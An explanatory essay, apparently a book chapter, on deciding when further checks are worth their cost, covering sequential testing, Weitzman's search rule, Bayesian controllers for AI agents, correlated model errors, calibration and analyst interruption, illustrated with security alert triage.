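Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, applies when one kind of check can be repeated. The tester multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the observations and stops when the product passes an upper or a lower limit. For a false-positive rate of α and a miss rate of β, the upper limit is approximately (1 − β) ÷ α and the lower limit is approximately β ÷ (1 − α).

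Suppose a controller examines independent pieces of evidence, each with 75% sensitivity and specificity, so that a suspicious one triples the odds of an attack and an innocent one divides them by three. For a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, the limits on the likelihood ratio are 95 and about 0.05. The controller therefore stops and acts once it has seen five more suspicious pieces than innocent ones, and stops and dismisses the alert once it has seen three more innocent than suspicious. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as this one's needs fewer observations on average. If every observation costs the same and the supply never runs out, the plan with the lowest expected loss has the same form, and the controller keeps gathering evidence while p lies between two fixed probabilities.

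*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) applies a related stopping rule to intrusions. Unlike in Wald's problem, the true state can change during the test, because an intrusion may begin at any time step with a fixed probability. The defender counts severe alerts, warnings and login attempts, updates the probability that an intrusion is under way, and takes a defensive action when that probability passes a threshold. The defender has a limited number of these actions, and the threshold depends on how many remain.

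Wald's rule does not tell a controller whether to use the detector or the analyst first. Martin Weitzman solved a problem of ordering in 1979, and Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box*, describe his solution. A searcher faces several closed boxes. Each contains a prize whose distribution the searcher knows, and each has a fee for opening it. The searcher may stop at any time and keep the best prize found. For each box, the *reservation price* u solves

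E[max(V − u, 0)] = fee,

where V is the unknown prize. It is the value of a prize in hand at which opening the box would just pay for itself. The optimal rule is to open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop when the best prize so far exceeds every remaining reservation price.

Suppose an investigator has time to pursue only one of two leads but can first scope either or both for $5 each. The first lead has a 10% chance of being worth $100, the second has a 50% chance of being worth $40, and each is otherwise worthless. Their reservation prices are $50 and $30, so the investigator scopes the first lead first, although its average value is half as high. If it turns out to be worth $100, the investigator stops searching, and otherwise scopes the second. This order has an expected payoff of $18.50, against $18 for the reverse order.

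Weitzman's rule requires each box to hold a separate prize. The detector and the analyst both report on the same alert, so a controller can't use reservation prices to choose between them. The rule is better suited to choosing which of several AI agents should investigate, which is close to the problem Fisch and colleagues study. Their controller has an initial estimate of how well each model will handle a request and can spend more resources to get a more accurate one. It may also select a model without getting the better estimate, and this small change to Weitzman's problem makes it intractable in general. They therefore use an approximation that reserves one model to be selected without inspection and applies Weitzman's rule to the rest.

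### A design for network defence

Benton, Goldman and colleagues (2016), in *Active Perception for Cyber Intrusion Detection and Defense*, designed a system that selectively uses expensive, accurate sensors to follow up cheap, inaccurate alerts. They wanted to reduce the "cry wolf effect", in which administrators ignore all warnings because so many have been false. They treat the value of information as the ideal basis for choosing checks, but consider it infeasible to calculate exactly.

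The example is loosely based on Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. An attacker tricks a user at a military base into opening a website that installs malware on the user's workstation. The malware then searches the network for the base's command-and-control server, which sets off the first alerts. The defence considers two explanations, an attacker on the workstation or a badly configured program looking for its own server, and rates both "plausible".

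The defence must decide whether to quarantine the workstation, which limits the damage if there is an attacker but disrupts the base's work if there is none. It first searches past alerts to try to rule out an attack, because this takes fewer resources than a forensic probe. The search finds signs of a phishing email. A forensic probe of the workstation then finds an unauthorised process with full administrative rights, and the defence concludes that an attack is under way. The target could still be either a web server or the command-and-control server. The defence may isolate the workstation or divert the attacker to a decoy network to learn more. When the malware tries to break into other workstations, the target becomes clear, and the defence should quarantine the first workstation and watch the others closely.

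The planned trigger for these follow-up checks is only loosely based on value of information. When the system finds an explanation neither likely nor unlikely, it looks up how much harm the event would do. If the harm is great, it looks for sensors that could settle the question and sends a request to a separate component, which grants or refuses it based on the machine's importance and the resources available. The likelihoods are rough grades rather than numbers, so they can't be used to calculate expected loss. A rule that starts from uncertainty can also miss the alerts most worth checking, as in the worked example.

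A second component decides in advance where to switch on sensors. It chooses the set of sensors that maximises

Σₖ [ Σₕ W(h) × E(k, h) − C(k) ] × xₖ

subject to limits on the resources of each machine and of the network as a whole. Here xₖ is 1 if sensor k is on and 0 if it is off. W(h) is the importance of a possible attack h, E(k, h) is the value of sensor k for investigating that attack, and C(k) is the cost of the sensor. The cost rises with the number of reports the sensor is likely to produce, because reports take up the attention of scarce staff. A variant adds a reward for every possible attack that at least one sensor covers.

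Benton and colleagues ran this component on an imaginary network with 4 servers, 14 workstations and 7 routers. They counted 171 possible attacks, one for each pair of endpoints, counting the internet as an endpoint.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a sensor | Same for all | Rises with traffic | Rises with traffic | Rises with traffic |
| Aim | Coverage | Coverage, then value | Coverage, then value | Coverage, then value |
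| Resources | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Sensors switched on | 6 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Attacks covered | 171 | 171 | 170 | 159 |
| Value score | 1,192 | 1,680 | 1,657 | 1,263 |

These are the paper's only measurements, and they show that the optimiser can cover almost every path with limited resources. The "value" in the last row is a weaker measure than the expected reduction in loss. Benton and colleagues assumed that every sensor on an attack's path was equally informative, and the formula adds the sensors' values, so a second sensor on a path counts as much as the first. They do not report how many alerts each arrangement would send to staff.

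They only demonstrated the follow-up checks. A web demonstration stepped through the scripted attack, and a small prototype used hand-written rules to match each kind of report to sensors that might explain it. They had not yet connected the prototype to their defence system. They ran no live attacks, measured no detection rates and involved no analysts, so the study gives no evidence that the design reduces the cry-wolf effect.

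### A Bayesian controller for AI agents

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent*, propose much the same loop for systems of AI agents. The language models are unchanged, and a separate controller treats their messages as evidence. The controller keeps probabilities for the facts that matter to the decision and updates them after every message. The paper reports no measurements.

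One example is a system failure with three possible causes: a memory leak, a timing fault or a change in an outside service. Different agents inspect logs, review recent code and summarise the circumstances. The controller updates the probability of each cause and chooses whether to ask another agent, run a diagnostic tool or call a human operator.

To use an agent's message, the controller has to convert its free text into a likelihood ratio. Papamarkou and colleagues propose training a statistical model on past tasks to predict the true outcome from the message, then dividing the prediction by the base rate. They warn against using an agent's stated confidence, which is often too high, unless the controller first calibrates it against outcomes. The method needs past cases with known answers. A software team gets these from its tests, but a security centre may never learn whether an alert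 it dismissed was an attack.

The update also includes a reliability weight for each agent:

new belief in y ∝ old belief in y × (likelihood of the message if y is true)^α

This is Bayes' theorem when α = 1, and the controller ignores the agent when α = 0. Values in between make the controller more cautious. With α = 0.5, a positive result from the worked example's detector would multiply the odds by about 7 instead of 47.5, and the alert's probability would rise only from 0.12% to 0.8%.

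Papamarkou and colleagues suggest setting the weights from each agent's record. The controller adds up an agent's past prediction errors, measured by log-loss, and gives less weight to agents with larger totals. The formula needs correcting because the total grows with every task. An agent that gave the right outcome 90% probability on each of 100 tasks would have a total of about 10.5, while one that gave it 50% on each of five tasks would have about 3.5. The better agent would receive less weight because the controller had consulted it more often. Averaging the errors instead of adding them up would avoid this.

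They also describe a controller that learns across tasks which agent suits which kind of request. It keeps a probability distribution over each agent's competence and sometimes tries an agent whose competence is uncertain, to learn more about it.

### When checks share their mistakes

A controller that multiplies likelihood ratios as if every report were independent can become far too confident by counting the same evidence repeatedly. In the first example, the detector flagged an alert and the analyst then judged it benign, which left p at 1.4%. If the controller treated a rerun of the detector as new evidence, it would calculate that the $5 rerun was worth about $125. The detector would read the same logs and flag the alert again, raising p to 41%, and a third run would raise it to 97%. Allowing each check only once prevents this, but the controller could still double-count evidence from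 two AI agents that are nearly the same check.

Studies outside security suggest that language models' errors overlap a great deal. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Across four data sets, the correlation between the errors in two answers was 0.73 to 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. Asking a different model therefore gives more new information than asking the same one again, but much less than an independent opinion would.

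Even choosing a different model is complicated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. The study of small models, however, found no clear difference between models of the same family and others.

Voting does not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. (The vote also gave the weaker models as much say as the best one, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.)

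As a rough illustration, suppose two agents in a triage system each misjudge 10% of alerts. Both would be wrong on 1% of alerts if their errors were independent, but on 6.4% if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. In the second case, a controller that assumed independence would estimate the risk of a joint mistake at less than a sixth of its true value.

Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer several remedies. One is for the controller to learn how to interpret an agent's message in light of its earlier ones. Another is to add a hidden variable for the errors that several reports share, so that the reports are independent once that variable is known. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) does this by making each model's chance of error depend partly on a factor common to all the models and partly on noise of its own.

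The simpler remedy is to lower the reliability weights. Suppose an AI agent has 90% sensitivity and specificity, so that a "malicious" verdict multiplies the odds by 9. One such verdict raises an alert's probability of being malicious from 2% to 16%, and two independent ones raise it to 62%. If the second agent only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 16%, which is the result of setting the weight α to 0.5 for both agents. If the agents are independent, the same setting discards half the evidence. The controller therefore needs to know how far the agents' errors overlap. Their individual records don't show this, because two accurate agents that make identical mistakes would both get high weights.

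Their last resort is to abstain or escalate to a person when the controller's confidence is fragile. That is sensible, but it adds to the alert load. A centre that buys several overlapping AI checks may still need analysts for many of the alerts it hoped to settle automatically.

### Objections to the Bayesian controller

Papamarkou and colleagues answer several objections to their proposal. One is that a few probabilities cannot represent the complicated internal workings of modern AI. They reply that the probabilities only have to support the choice of action, however complicated the source of the evidence. Another is that writing down a likelihood for free text is the hardest part of the problem, and that the controller merely moves the difficulty there. They reply that the controller can learn the likelihoods from outcomes and recalibrate them, which again depends on having outcomes.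 A third is that probabilities hide the reasoning. They reply that the system can keep the agents' explanations and show them alongside the costs and uncertainties.

Some critics would rely on well-written prompts or fixed workflows instead of explicit probabilities. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that these work well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities limits them. They expect the Bayesian controller to do better on longer tasks with more tools and higher stakes, but they do not test this. They make a similar case against reinforcement learning and other methods that learn what to do without keeping an explicit belief. They think such a belief is most useful when the controller has to decide whether more evidence is worth gathering or when to call a person.

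Papamarkou and colleagues give their least satisfactory answer to the objection about computing time. Exact planning is too slow for large systems, so they would allow the controller to use one-step estimates of the reduction in expected loss, or even in uncertainty. Using the expected-loss estimate would still rule out the detector for the alert at 0.12%, and the uncertainty estimate doesn't account for how much loss mistakes cause. They also mention training a controller in advance to approximate longer plans, and they list scalable multi-step calculation as an open problem. For a centre with only a detector and an analyst, planning both steps exactly takes a few lines of arithmetic.

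## Does calculating the value of a check beat a simple confidence threshold?

Many systems use a simpler rule than value of information, asking a person or a larger model for help whenever the model's confidence in its best answer falls below a set level, such as 90%. With one check and fixed losses, calculating the value of a check can't beat well-placed thresholds, because the value rule is itself a pair of thresholds. The calculation can help more when losses, checks or prices vary. In published tests, though, the calculation's advantage over a well-tuned simple rule is inconsistent, and it depends more on accurate probabilities.

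### When the two rules are the same

The company in the worked example should ask its analyst about an alert when the probability of an attack is between 0.5% and 30%. Those limits depend on the losses, the analyst's accuracy and the $40 price. If none of these changes, the company can calculate both limits once and give them to the controller. When there are only two actions to choose from, there is never more than one such range, because the value of a check rises with the probability up to the action threshold and falls after it.

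Fisch and colleagues get a similar range in a market version of their model router. A platform offers a question to a specialist AI model at a stated price, and the model can pay for a better estimate of its own performance before it accepts. Paying for the estimate is worthwhile only when the platform's price lies between two limits. The model should accept without the estimate if the price is below the lower limit, and decline if it is above the upper one.

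A confidence threshold always gives a range centred on 50%, unlike the analyst's range. For example, a controller that requests a check whenever it is less than 90% confident will do so for alerts with a probability between 10% and 90%.

To see how much this matters, take the earlier queue of 1,000 alerts, with 600 at 0.1%, 300 at 1%, 80 at 10% and 20 at 40%. Suppose the controller takes the best available action on every alert it does not send for review.

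| Rule | Reviews | Expected loss, including reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Never review | 0 | $78,000 |
| Review below 95% confidence | 100 | $54,400 |
| Review below 99.5% confidence | 400 | $40,800 |
| Value of information | 380 | $40,000 |

The 99.5% threshold wastes 20 reviews on the alerts at 40%, but otherwise makes the same choices as the value rule and costs only 2% more. Where the threshold is set matters far more than how crude it is. A centre could find a good level by testing several on past alerts, though it would still need to know how those alerts turned out and what each kind of mistake cost.

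### When one pair of thresholds is not enough

A simple confidence threshold works poorly when losses differ from alert to alert. Suppose a missed attack costs $1,000 on a spare laptop, $10,000 on an ordinary workstation and $100,000 on an important server, while needless containment always costs $500.

| Machine | Range in which the analyst's review is worth $40 | What to do at 4.6% |
|---|---|---|
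| Spare laptop | 5% to 76% | Dismiss |
| Workstation | 0.5% to 30% | Review |
| Server | 0.05% to 4.3% | Contain |

In all three cases, the controller is 95.4% confident that the alert is harmless, so no single confidence threshold can give the right answer for each. The company could set a separate threshold for each class of machine, but it would then be using the value calculation, with the results stored in a table.

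When several checks are available, the limits for one also depend on which others could follow it. With more than two possible explanations, confidence in the leading one also doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided. A controller that is 60% sure of a memory leak might put the other 40% on one rival cause or spread it over ten. The value of a test depends on whether it can separate the leading explanation from rivals that call for a different response.

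Prices change too. If a review cost $80 instead of $40, the analyst's range would shrink to between 0.9% and 28%. Someone only has to enter the new price to update the value rule, but would have to retune a confidence threshold.

### Tests on AI agents

The studies below used benchmark tasks, recorded data or simulated attacks, and none measured working analysts. In most of them, the experimenters chose the penalty for each check.

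Dong and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. Their agent uses a language model to estimate the probability of each thing the user might want. For every question the agent could ask, the model predicts the likely answers and re-estimates the probabilities given each one. The agent then uses the one-step rule from the previous section to decide whether to ask a question or act.

The main test combines two guessing games. In one, the agent identifies an animal from a list of 100, with 1 point for a correct answer. In the other, it reads real conversations between doctors and patients and chooses among 15 diseases, with 10 points for a correct answer. Dong and colleagues compared the value rule with confidence thresholds, fixed numbers of questions and asking no questions, and tried nine settings for the rules that needed tuning. The scores below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, after subtracting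 the penalty for asking questions.

| Price of a question | Best simple rule at that price | Its score | Value rule's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask below 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask below 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask below 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The table shows only the simple rule that turned out best at each price, so the simple rules had the benefit of hindsight. The value rule needed no tuning and still did better at the three lower prices. The best simple rule kept changing as the price rose, which supports using a rule that takes the price as an input.

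The value rule lost at the two highest prices. Its negative score at 0.20 suggests that the model overestimated how much the answers would help, though the result could also be bad luck. With accurate probabilities, the agent would ask a question only when the expected gain exceeded the price, so on average it would do at least as well as if it asked nothing. Dong and colleagues report that across all their tests, including recommending flights and shopping from vague requests, the value rule matched or beat the best tuned rule in 18 of 20 conditions.

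Their agent does not count the resources used by the calculation itself. In Fisch and colleagues' main experiments, the router starts with estimates of each AI model's performance that take little computation, and must use more to get better ones. For mathematics problems, the better estimate comes from a small model that reads the first 20 tokens (word fragments) of an attempted solution. For factual questions, it comes from a model that also reads any documents the candidate model has retrieved. In a third test, the router chooses among more than 100 models, and the better estimate is a prediction from the question alone.

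The score is the *regret* (the shortfall from the best model in hindsight) plus the cost of the better estimates. Lower is better, and the figures are averages over a range of prices.

| Rule | Mathematics | Factual questions | Over 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy a better estimate | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.393 |
| Always buy all of them | 0.128 | 0.141 | 2.356 |
| Buy where the cheap estimates are close | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.389 |
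| Value of information | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.386 |

The rule that buys estimates in close contests performs almost as well as the value rule. One method was significantly better than all the others in only five of the 31 combinations of task and price. The value rule was best in one of these, the close-contest rule in two, and never buying a better estimate in the other two.

However, Fisch and colleagues gave the close-contest rule the same number of checks as the value rule had used, because the close-contest rule doesn't set that number itself. Choosing the same number of checks at random gave much worse results, with a score of 0.175 on the mathematics problems. The value calculation therefore seems to have helped mainly by setting the number of checks, while a simple ranking could allocate them nearly as well. A security centre with fixed analyst hours already has a limit on its checks,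 so it may gain less from the full calculation.

A formula can also resemble a value calculation without being one. In *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a controller score each step that an AI agent might take next, such as searching, checking its answer or stopping:

score = expected gain − λ₁ × cost of a step − λ₂ × uncertainty − λ₃ × redundancy

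The language model estimates gain and uncertainty, each between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the weights λ. Liu and colleagues tried this on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one article. F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

| Method | F1 | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold controller | 0.13 | 350 |
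| One search, then an answer | 0.16 | 451 |
| ReAct | 0.27 | 547 |
| Scoring formula | 0.24 | 1,294 |

ReAct lets the language model alternate between reasoning and searching, and decide when to stop. It gave better answers than the scoring formula with less than half the tokens. The formula gave better answers than the threshold controller, but used almost four times as many tokens. Adding a check for searches with similar meanings cut the formula's token use by 10.6%, but it still used more than twice as many tokens as ReAct.

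The model's estimates of gain had a correlation of only 0.15 with final answer quality, and its estimates of uncertainty had a correlation of 0.01. Liu and colleagues accept that these numbers are rough signals rather than calibrated probabilities, and present the formula as a way to make an agent's choices easier to inspect. The formula doesn't calculate net value, because its terms have no common unit and the estimated gain isn't tied to an actual reduction in loss.

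Some of the benefit that a study attributes to a decision formula may come from having any explicit rule. Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, tested an agent that schedules meetings from requests with up to four missing details. In one version, a single prompt let the language model decide whether to ask the user a question or schedule the meeting. In another, the model first judged whether it had every detail, and a fixed rule then scheduled the meeting if it did and asked a question if it didn't. With a small IBM model, the version with the rule always succeeded, while the single-prompt version succeeded 75% of the time when two details were missing and 10% when all four were.

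The explicit rule also made faults easier to find. With another small model, success fell to 75% when one detail was missing. Sun traced the failures to the component that wrote the questions, which was asking about details the user had already given, and fixed that component without changing the rule.

This rule involves no losses, prices or expected values. It suits scheduling because a missing detail makes success impossible, so asking is almost always right. Sun also mentions Amin's *Bayesian Orchestration of Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), which is closer to the Bayesian controller. It treats coordinating several language models as a sequence of Bayesian decisions and calculates the value of information. Sun's experiments don't include Amin's method, so they can't show whether those calculations would improve on a simple explicit rule.

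### Rules that ask for something else

Some alternatives, such as the learned policy in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, aim for a target rate of correct answers instead of assigning a numerical penalty to every mistake. The paper's experiments compare this policy with a rule that applies fixed thresholds to the expensive model's uncertainty. The costs below are for 200 questions, with LLaMA-2-7B as the cheap model and GPT-4o as the expensive one. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

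| Benchmark and target | Learned policy | Fixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 90% | 6.6 cents | 9.2 cents |
| MMLU, 90% | 7.9 cents | 17.0 cents |
| HotpotQA, 80% | 4.6 cents | 4.6 cents |
| MMLU, 80% | 7.6 cents | 7.6 cents |

The learned policy was much cheaper at the 90% target but no cheaper at the 80% target, probably because of the number of rounds. At 90%, the fixed thresholds averaged exactly two rounds of calls per question, while the learned policy averaged 1.3 on HotpotQA and 1.1 on MMLU because it gave only some questions a second round. At 80%, both methods stopped after one round, so the learned policy had no second round to skip.

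The guarantee has two limitations. It counts a question as a success if no available sequence of calls would have produced the correct answer. It also applies to a set of answers, and at the 90% target the learned policy returned a little over two answers per question on average, so somebody still has to choose between them. For an alert, a set containing both "malicious" and "benign" in effect refers it to an analyst.

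When attacks are rare, a controller can also meet an accuracy target without catching any of them. If 2% of alerts are attacks, calling every alert benign is correct 98% of the time, which meets a 90% target. A security centre would need a separate guarantee for real attacks, and enough examples of them to test it.

Another weakness of confidence thresholds is that they don't account for whether the expert will do better than the machine. *Learning to defer* addresses this by training a model on cases that have both a known outcome and an expert's judgement, so that it learns which cases the expert handles more reliably. If all mistakes are equally harmful and the expert charges nothing, the model should hand over a case when the expert is more likely to be right. If some mistakes are more harmful than others, it should compare the expected losses, adding the expert's fee to the loss from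 deferring. Jalalvand and colleagues applied this approach to prioritising security alerts in 2025.

The approach fits centres where the analyst's verdict is final. In the worked example, following the analyst's verdict on an alert at 40% led to a worse result, and a well-trained deferral rule would not send that alert to the analyst. To train the rule, the centre needs analysts' verdicts on all kinds of alert, including those that a machine would normally handle alone.

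In *Dynamic Alert Prioritization for Real-time Situational Awareness*, Kim and Dán (2025) choose alerts by uncertainty, described in an earlier section as the wrong guide. Their aim is different, though, because their defender wants an accurate picture of how far an attacker has got and hasn't yet chosen a response.

The model represents a network as a set of conditions, such as "the attacker controls this router", linked by exploits that lead from one to another. At each step the attacker may try some exploits, and detectors raise both true and false alerts. The defender keeps a probability for each possible state of the attack, picks alerts to investigate and updates the probabilities with the findings, which may be wrong. One policy picks the alerts whose investigation should reduce entropy the most. Another, which takes less computation, picks the most ambiguous alerts.

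In simulations, these policies reduced the mean squared error of the defender's beliefs by up to 50% compared with simpler policies. The advantage held when many alerts were false and when the simulated investigators made mistakes. This is good evidence that results from one investigation should influence the choice of the next. A lower error doesn't show that the defender would make better decisions, because the measure gives an error about an unimportant machine the same weight as an equal error about a vital one. Kim and Dán's measure makes most sense when the same beliefs will guide many later responses and nobody can yet say what each response will be worth.

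### When the probabilities are wrong

The value rule needs *calibrated* probabilities. For example, about one in a hundred of the alerts that a controller rates at 1% should be attacks.

A tuned threshold can work even when a detector's probabilities are wrong, as long as the detector ranks alerts in the right order. Suppose it gives each alert a third of its true probability, so that an alert with a true probability of 1% scores 0.33%. The value rule then estimates that an analyst's review is worth $25, less than its $40 price, and dismisses the alert, although the review is really worth $85. A centre that tuned its thresholds on past outcomes would have set them lower and would still choose the right alerts.

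A calibration error changes what the controller does only if it moves an alert across a limit. Fisch and colleagues tried a second statistical model with somewhat better calibrated uncertainty ranges, but the router's total score did not improve. Dong and colleagues found that their models were reasonably well calibrated in the animal game but less so in the disease game, where more was at stake.

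In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) tested calibration on UNSW-NB15, a public set of network records labelled as attacks or harmless traffic. They trained two standard classifiers and treated each test record as an alert. They counted a missed attack as 10 units of loss and a false alarm as 1, so the action threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or 9.1%.

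| Classifier and rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, raw score of 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, raw score of 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, calibrated score of 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, raw score of 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, raw score of 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
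| Random forest, calibrated score of 9.1% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The calibrated rule reduces the loss by 83% for logistic regression and 93% for the random forest, compared with a 50% threshold on raw scores. It is unclear how much of this reduction comes from calibration, because Chowdhury and Tanvir changed the scores and the threshold together. With calibrated scores, the loss rose rapidly as they raised the threshold, so the lower threshold probably accounts for much of the reduction. They give no result for raw scores with a 9.1% threshold, which would settle the question.

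They also added a safety rule that escalates highly uncertain alerts even below the threshold. The rule could never have had any effect, because they defined high uncertainty as a calibrated probability between 45% and 55%, and the controller already escalates everything above 9.1%.

The improvement comes with a much larger alert load. The calibrated rule escalates 28,844 more alerts than the 50% rule with logistic regression, and 33,296 more with the random forest. Most of these extra alerts are real attacks, because this data set contains tens of thousands of them. In a queue where only 2% of alerts are real, most of the extra escalations would probably be false alarms.

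No analysts made these decisions. The 70% rule assumes an analyst who trusts the raw score too much and escalates only when it is high. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed an experiment with 40 students and practitioners but left it for future work. They also compare only thresholds, with no penalty for a review that finds a real attack. Their result therefore supports setting the action threshold correctly but doesn't test the value rule.

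Recalibration is the usual remedy for bad probabilities. The centre collects alerts with known outcomes and fits a curve that turns each raw score into the observed share of attacks. Chowdhury and Tanvir used an S-shaped curve for logistic regression. For the random forest, they used isotonic regression, which allows any curve that never falls as the score rises.

The curve needs adjusting when the base rate changes. If attacks and harmless events still look the same as before but their proportions have shifted, the correction is

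new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds).

Suppose half the training examples were attacks, but only 2% of alerts in deployment are. Correcting for this difference turns a score of 50% into 2% and a score of 90% into 16%.

A centre also has to check calibration at the low end of the scale, where its thresholds lie. The common test sorts scores into ten equal bands and compares the average score in each band with the share of alerts that were attacks. In the worked example, the analyst's lower limit of 0.5% and the action threshold of 4.8% both fall in the lowest band. The test could show excellent agreement in that band even if the controller mixed up alerts that had a 0.1% chance of being attacks with alerts that had a 1% chance.

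### When the losses are guesses

Few companies know what a missed attack costs. The table gives the total expected loss, including reviews, for the 1,000-alert queue when the controller uses the wrong figure for that cost.

| True cost of a missed attack | Controller assumes $10,000 | Controller assumes $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $40,000 | $86,100 |
| $100,000 | $193,000 | $118,500 |

Both errors are expensive. When the true cost is $10,000, a controller that assumes $100,000 has a higher expected loss than the $78,000 of a controller with the right figure but no analyst. The mistaken controller pays for 600 reviews of very unlikely attacks and contains 80 machines, most of which an analyst could have cleared.

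Smaller errors may do no harm. A *sensitivity analysis* varies an uncertain input to find where the decisions change. For this queue, the controller makes the same choices for any cost of a missed attack between about $6,400 and $40,500. A company that is confident its cost falls in that range doesn't need a better estimate. A real queue has alerts at every probability rather than in four groups, so each adjustment to the estimate would change some decisions, but only for alerts close to a limit, where a mistake would cost little.

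Chowdhury and Tanvir report that their calibrated rule still had the lowest loss when they varied the ratio of the two costs from 5:1 to 20:1. A centre should also test the harder case, where the controller keeps its original limits while the true losses change.

Sensitivity analysis works on the other inputs too. For instance, if the analyst's false-positive rate were 5% instead of 1%, reviews would start to be worth $40 at 0.7% instead of 0.5%. A company unsure of the false-positive rate would therefore have few decisions to reconsider.

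### When nobody reviewed the alert

Recalibration and threshold tuning both need known outcomes, and a centre seldom learns the outcome of an alert it dismissed. Suppose the 600 alerts that the controller rates at 0.1% each really have a 1% chance of being an attack. The centre then dismisses about six attacks in each queue, at a cost of $60,000. Its records won't show the error unless an attack is discovered some other way. If the centre then retrains its detector and counts every dismissed alert as harmless, the detector will rate similar alerts even lower.

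The reviewed alerts have imperfect labels as well. Among alerts at 1%, the analyst from the worked example correctly flags 0.9% of the total and wrongly flags another 0.99%, so the verdicts suggest that 1.9% are attacks. If the centre knows the analyst's accuracy, it can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Here that gives (1.89% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 1%. When attacks are very rare, a small error in the false-positive rate changes the corrected estimate a great deal, because nearly all the flagged alerts are false alarms.

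The centre can learn about dismissed alerts by sending a random sample of them to analysts. The value rule as described so far would never select these *audits*. A review of an alert at 0.1% is worth only $4 to the decision about that alert, and the rule doesn't include the value of what the centre might learn about later ones. If all 600 alerts were really at 1%, reviewing them would have a net value of about $27,000 per queue.

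Auditing 5% of them takes 30 reviews and costs $1,200 per queue, which adds 8% to the analysts' 380 reviews. After 20 queues, the centre has audited 600 dismissed alerts. If none was an attack, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%, the point at which reviews start to pay. If the true rate were 1%, the sample would contain about six attacks. (An analyst with the accuracy assumed here would also flag about six harmless alerts, so somebody should examine the flagged ones again.)

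The sample has to be random. If analysts pick the dismissed alerts that look suspicious, they will find more attacks, but the centre can't use the result to estimate the attack rate among the rest. When it retrains the detector, the centre should give each audited alert a weight of 20, because it represents 20 dismissed alerts. The centre can audit more heavily just below the review limit, where a small error in the probability is most likely to change the decision, provided it records the audit rate for each group and adjusts the weights to match.

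## What does an analyst's attention cost, and what does it buy?

The price a trigger uses for an analyst's time should account for the other work a review disrupts as well as the analyst's wage. If an analyst earns $60 an hour and spends 12 minutes on an alert, the wage comes to $12. The review may also interrupt a harder investigation, and it delays every alert behind it by 12 minutes. The $40 price in the worked example leaves some room for this disruption, but it stays the same whether the analysts are idle or a day behind.

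The benefit varies as well. Analysts make mistakes, and some of their correct verdicts only repeat what the detector had already shown.

### The cost of an interruption

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, calculated when a computer should interrupt someone with a message. The three Microsoft researchers first presented the paper in 1999, and their messages were emails. They assumed that people check their inboxes from time to time anyway, so an alert only lets them act sooner. The computer should send the alert if the loss it avoids by saving time exceeds the cost of the interruption:

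net value of an alert = (t′ − t) × Σᵢ C(Hᵢ) p(Hᵢ) − Σⱼ C(Fⱼ) p(Fⱼ)

Here t is the time of the alert, and t′ is when the person is expected to check unprompted. Each Hᵢ is a level of urgency, with probability p(Hᵢ) and a loss C(Hᵢ) for every hour of delay. Each Fⱼ is something the person may be doing, such as writing or sitting in a meeting, and C(Fⱼ) is the loss from interrupting it.

Take an alert with a 2% chance of being an attack, and suppose that an attacker left alone does another $500 of damage every hour. Waiting then costs $10 an hour on average. If the analyst will next look at the queue in an hour and a half, an immediate interruption is worth $15. There is a 70% chance that the analyst is deep in a serious investigation, where an interruption would cost $30, and a 30% chance that the work is routine and an interruption would cost $5. The expected cost is $22.50, so the alert should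 wait. At a 10% chance of an attack, the interruption would be worth $75, and the alert should go through at once. (These figures are invented.)

Grouping alerts can make an interruption worthwhile. An alert at 2% is worth $15, which doesn't justify an interruption that costs $27, but three such alerts are worth $45 together, so a single message about all of them is worth sending. Horvitz and colleagues point out that adding the values overstates the total when the messages concern the same thing, as alerts from one machine often do.

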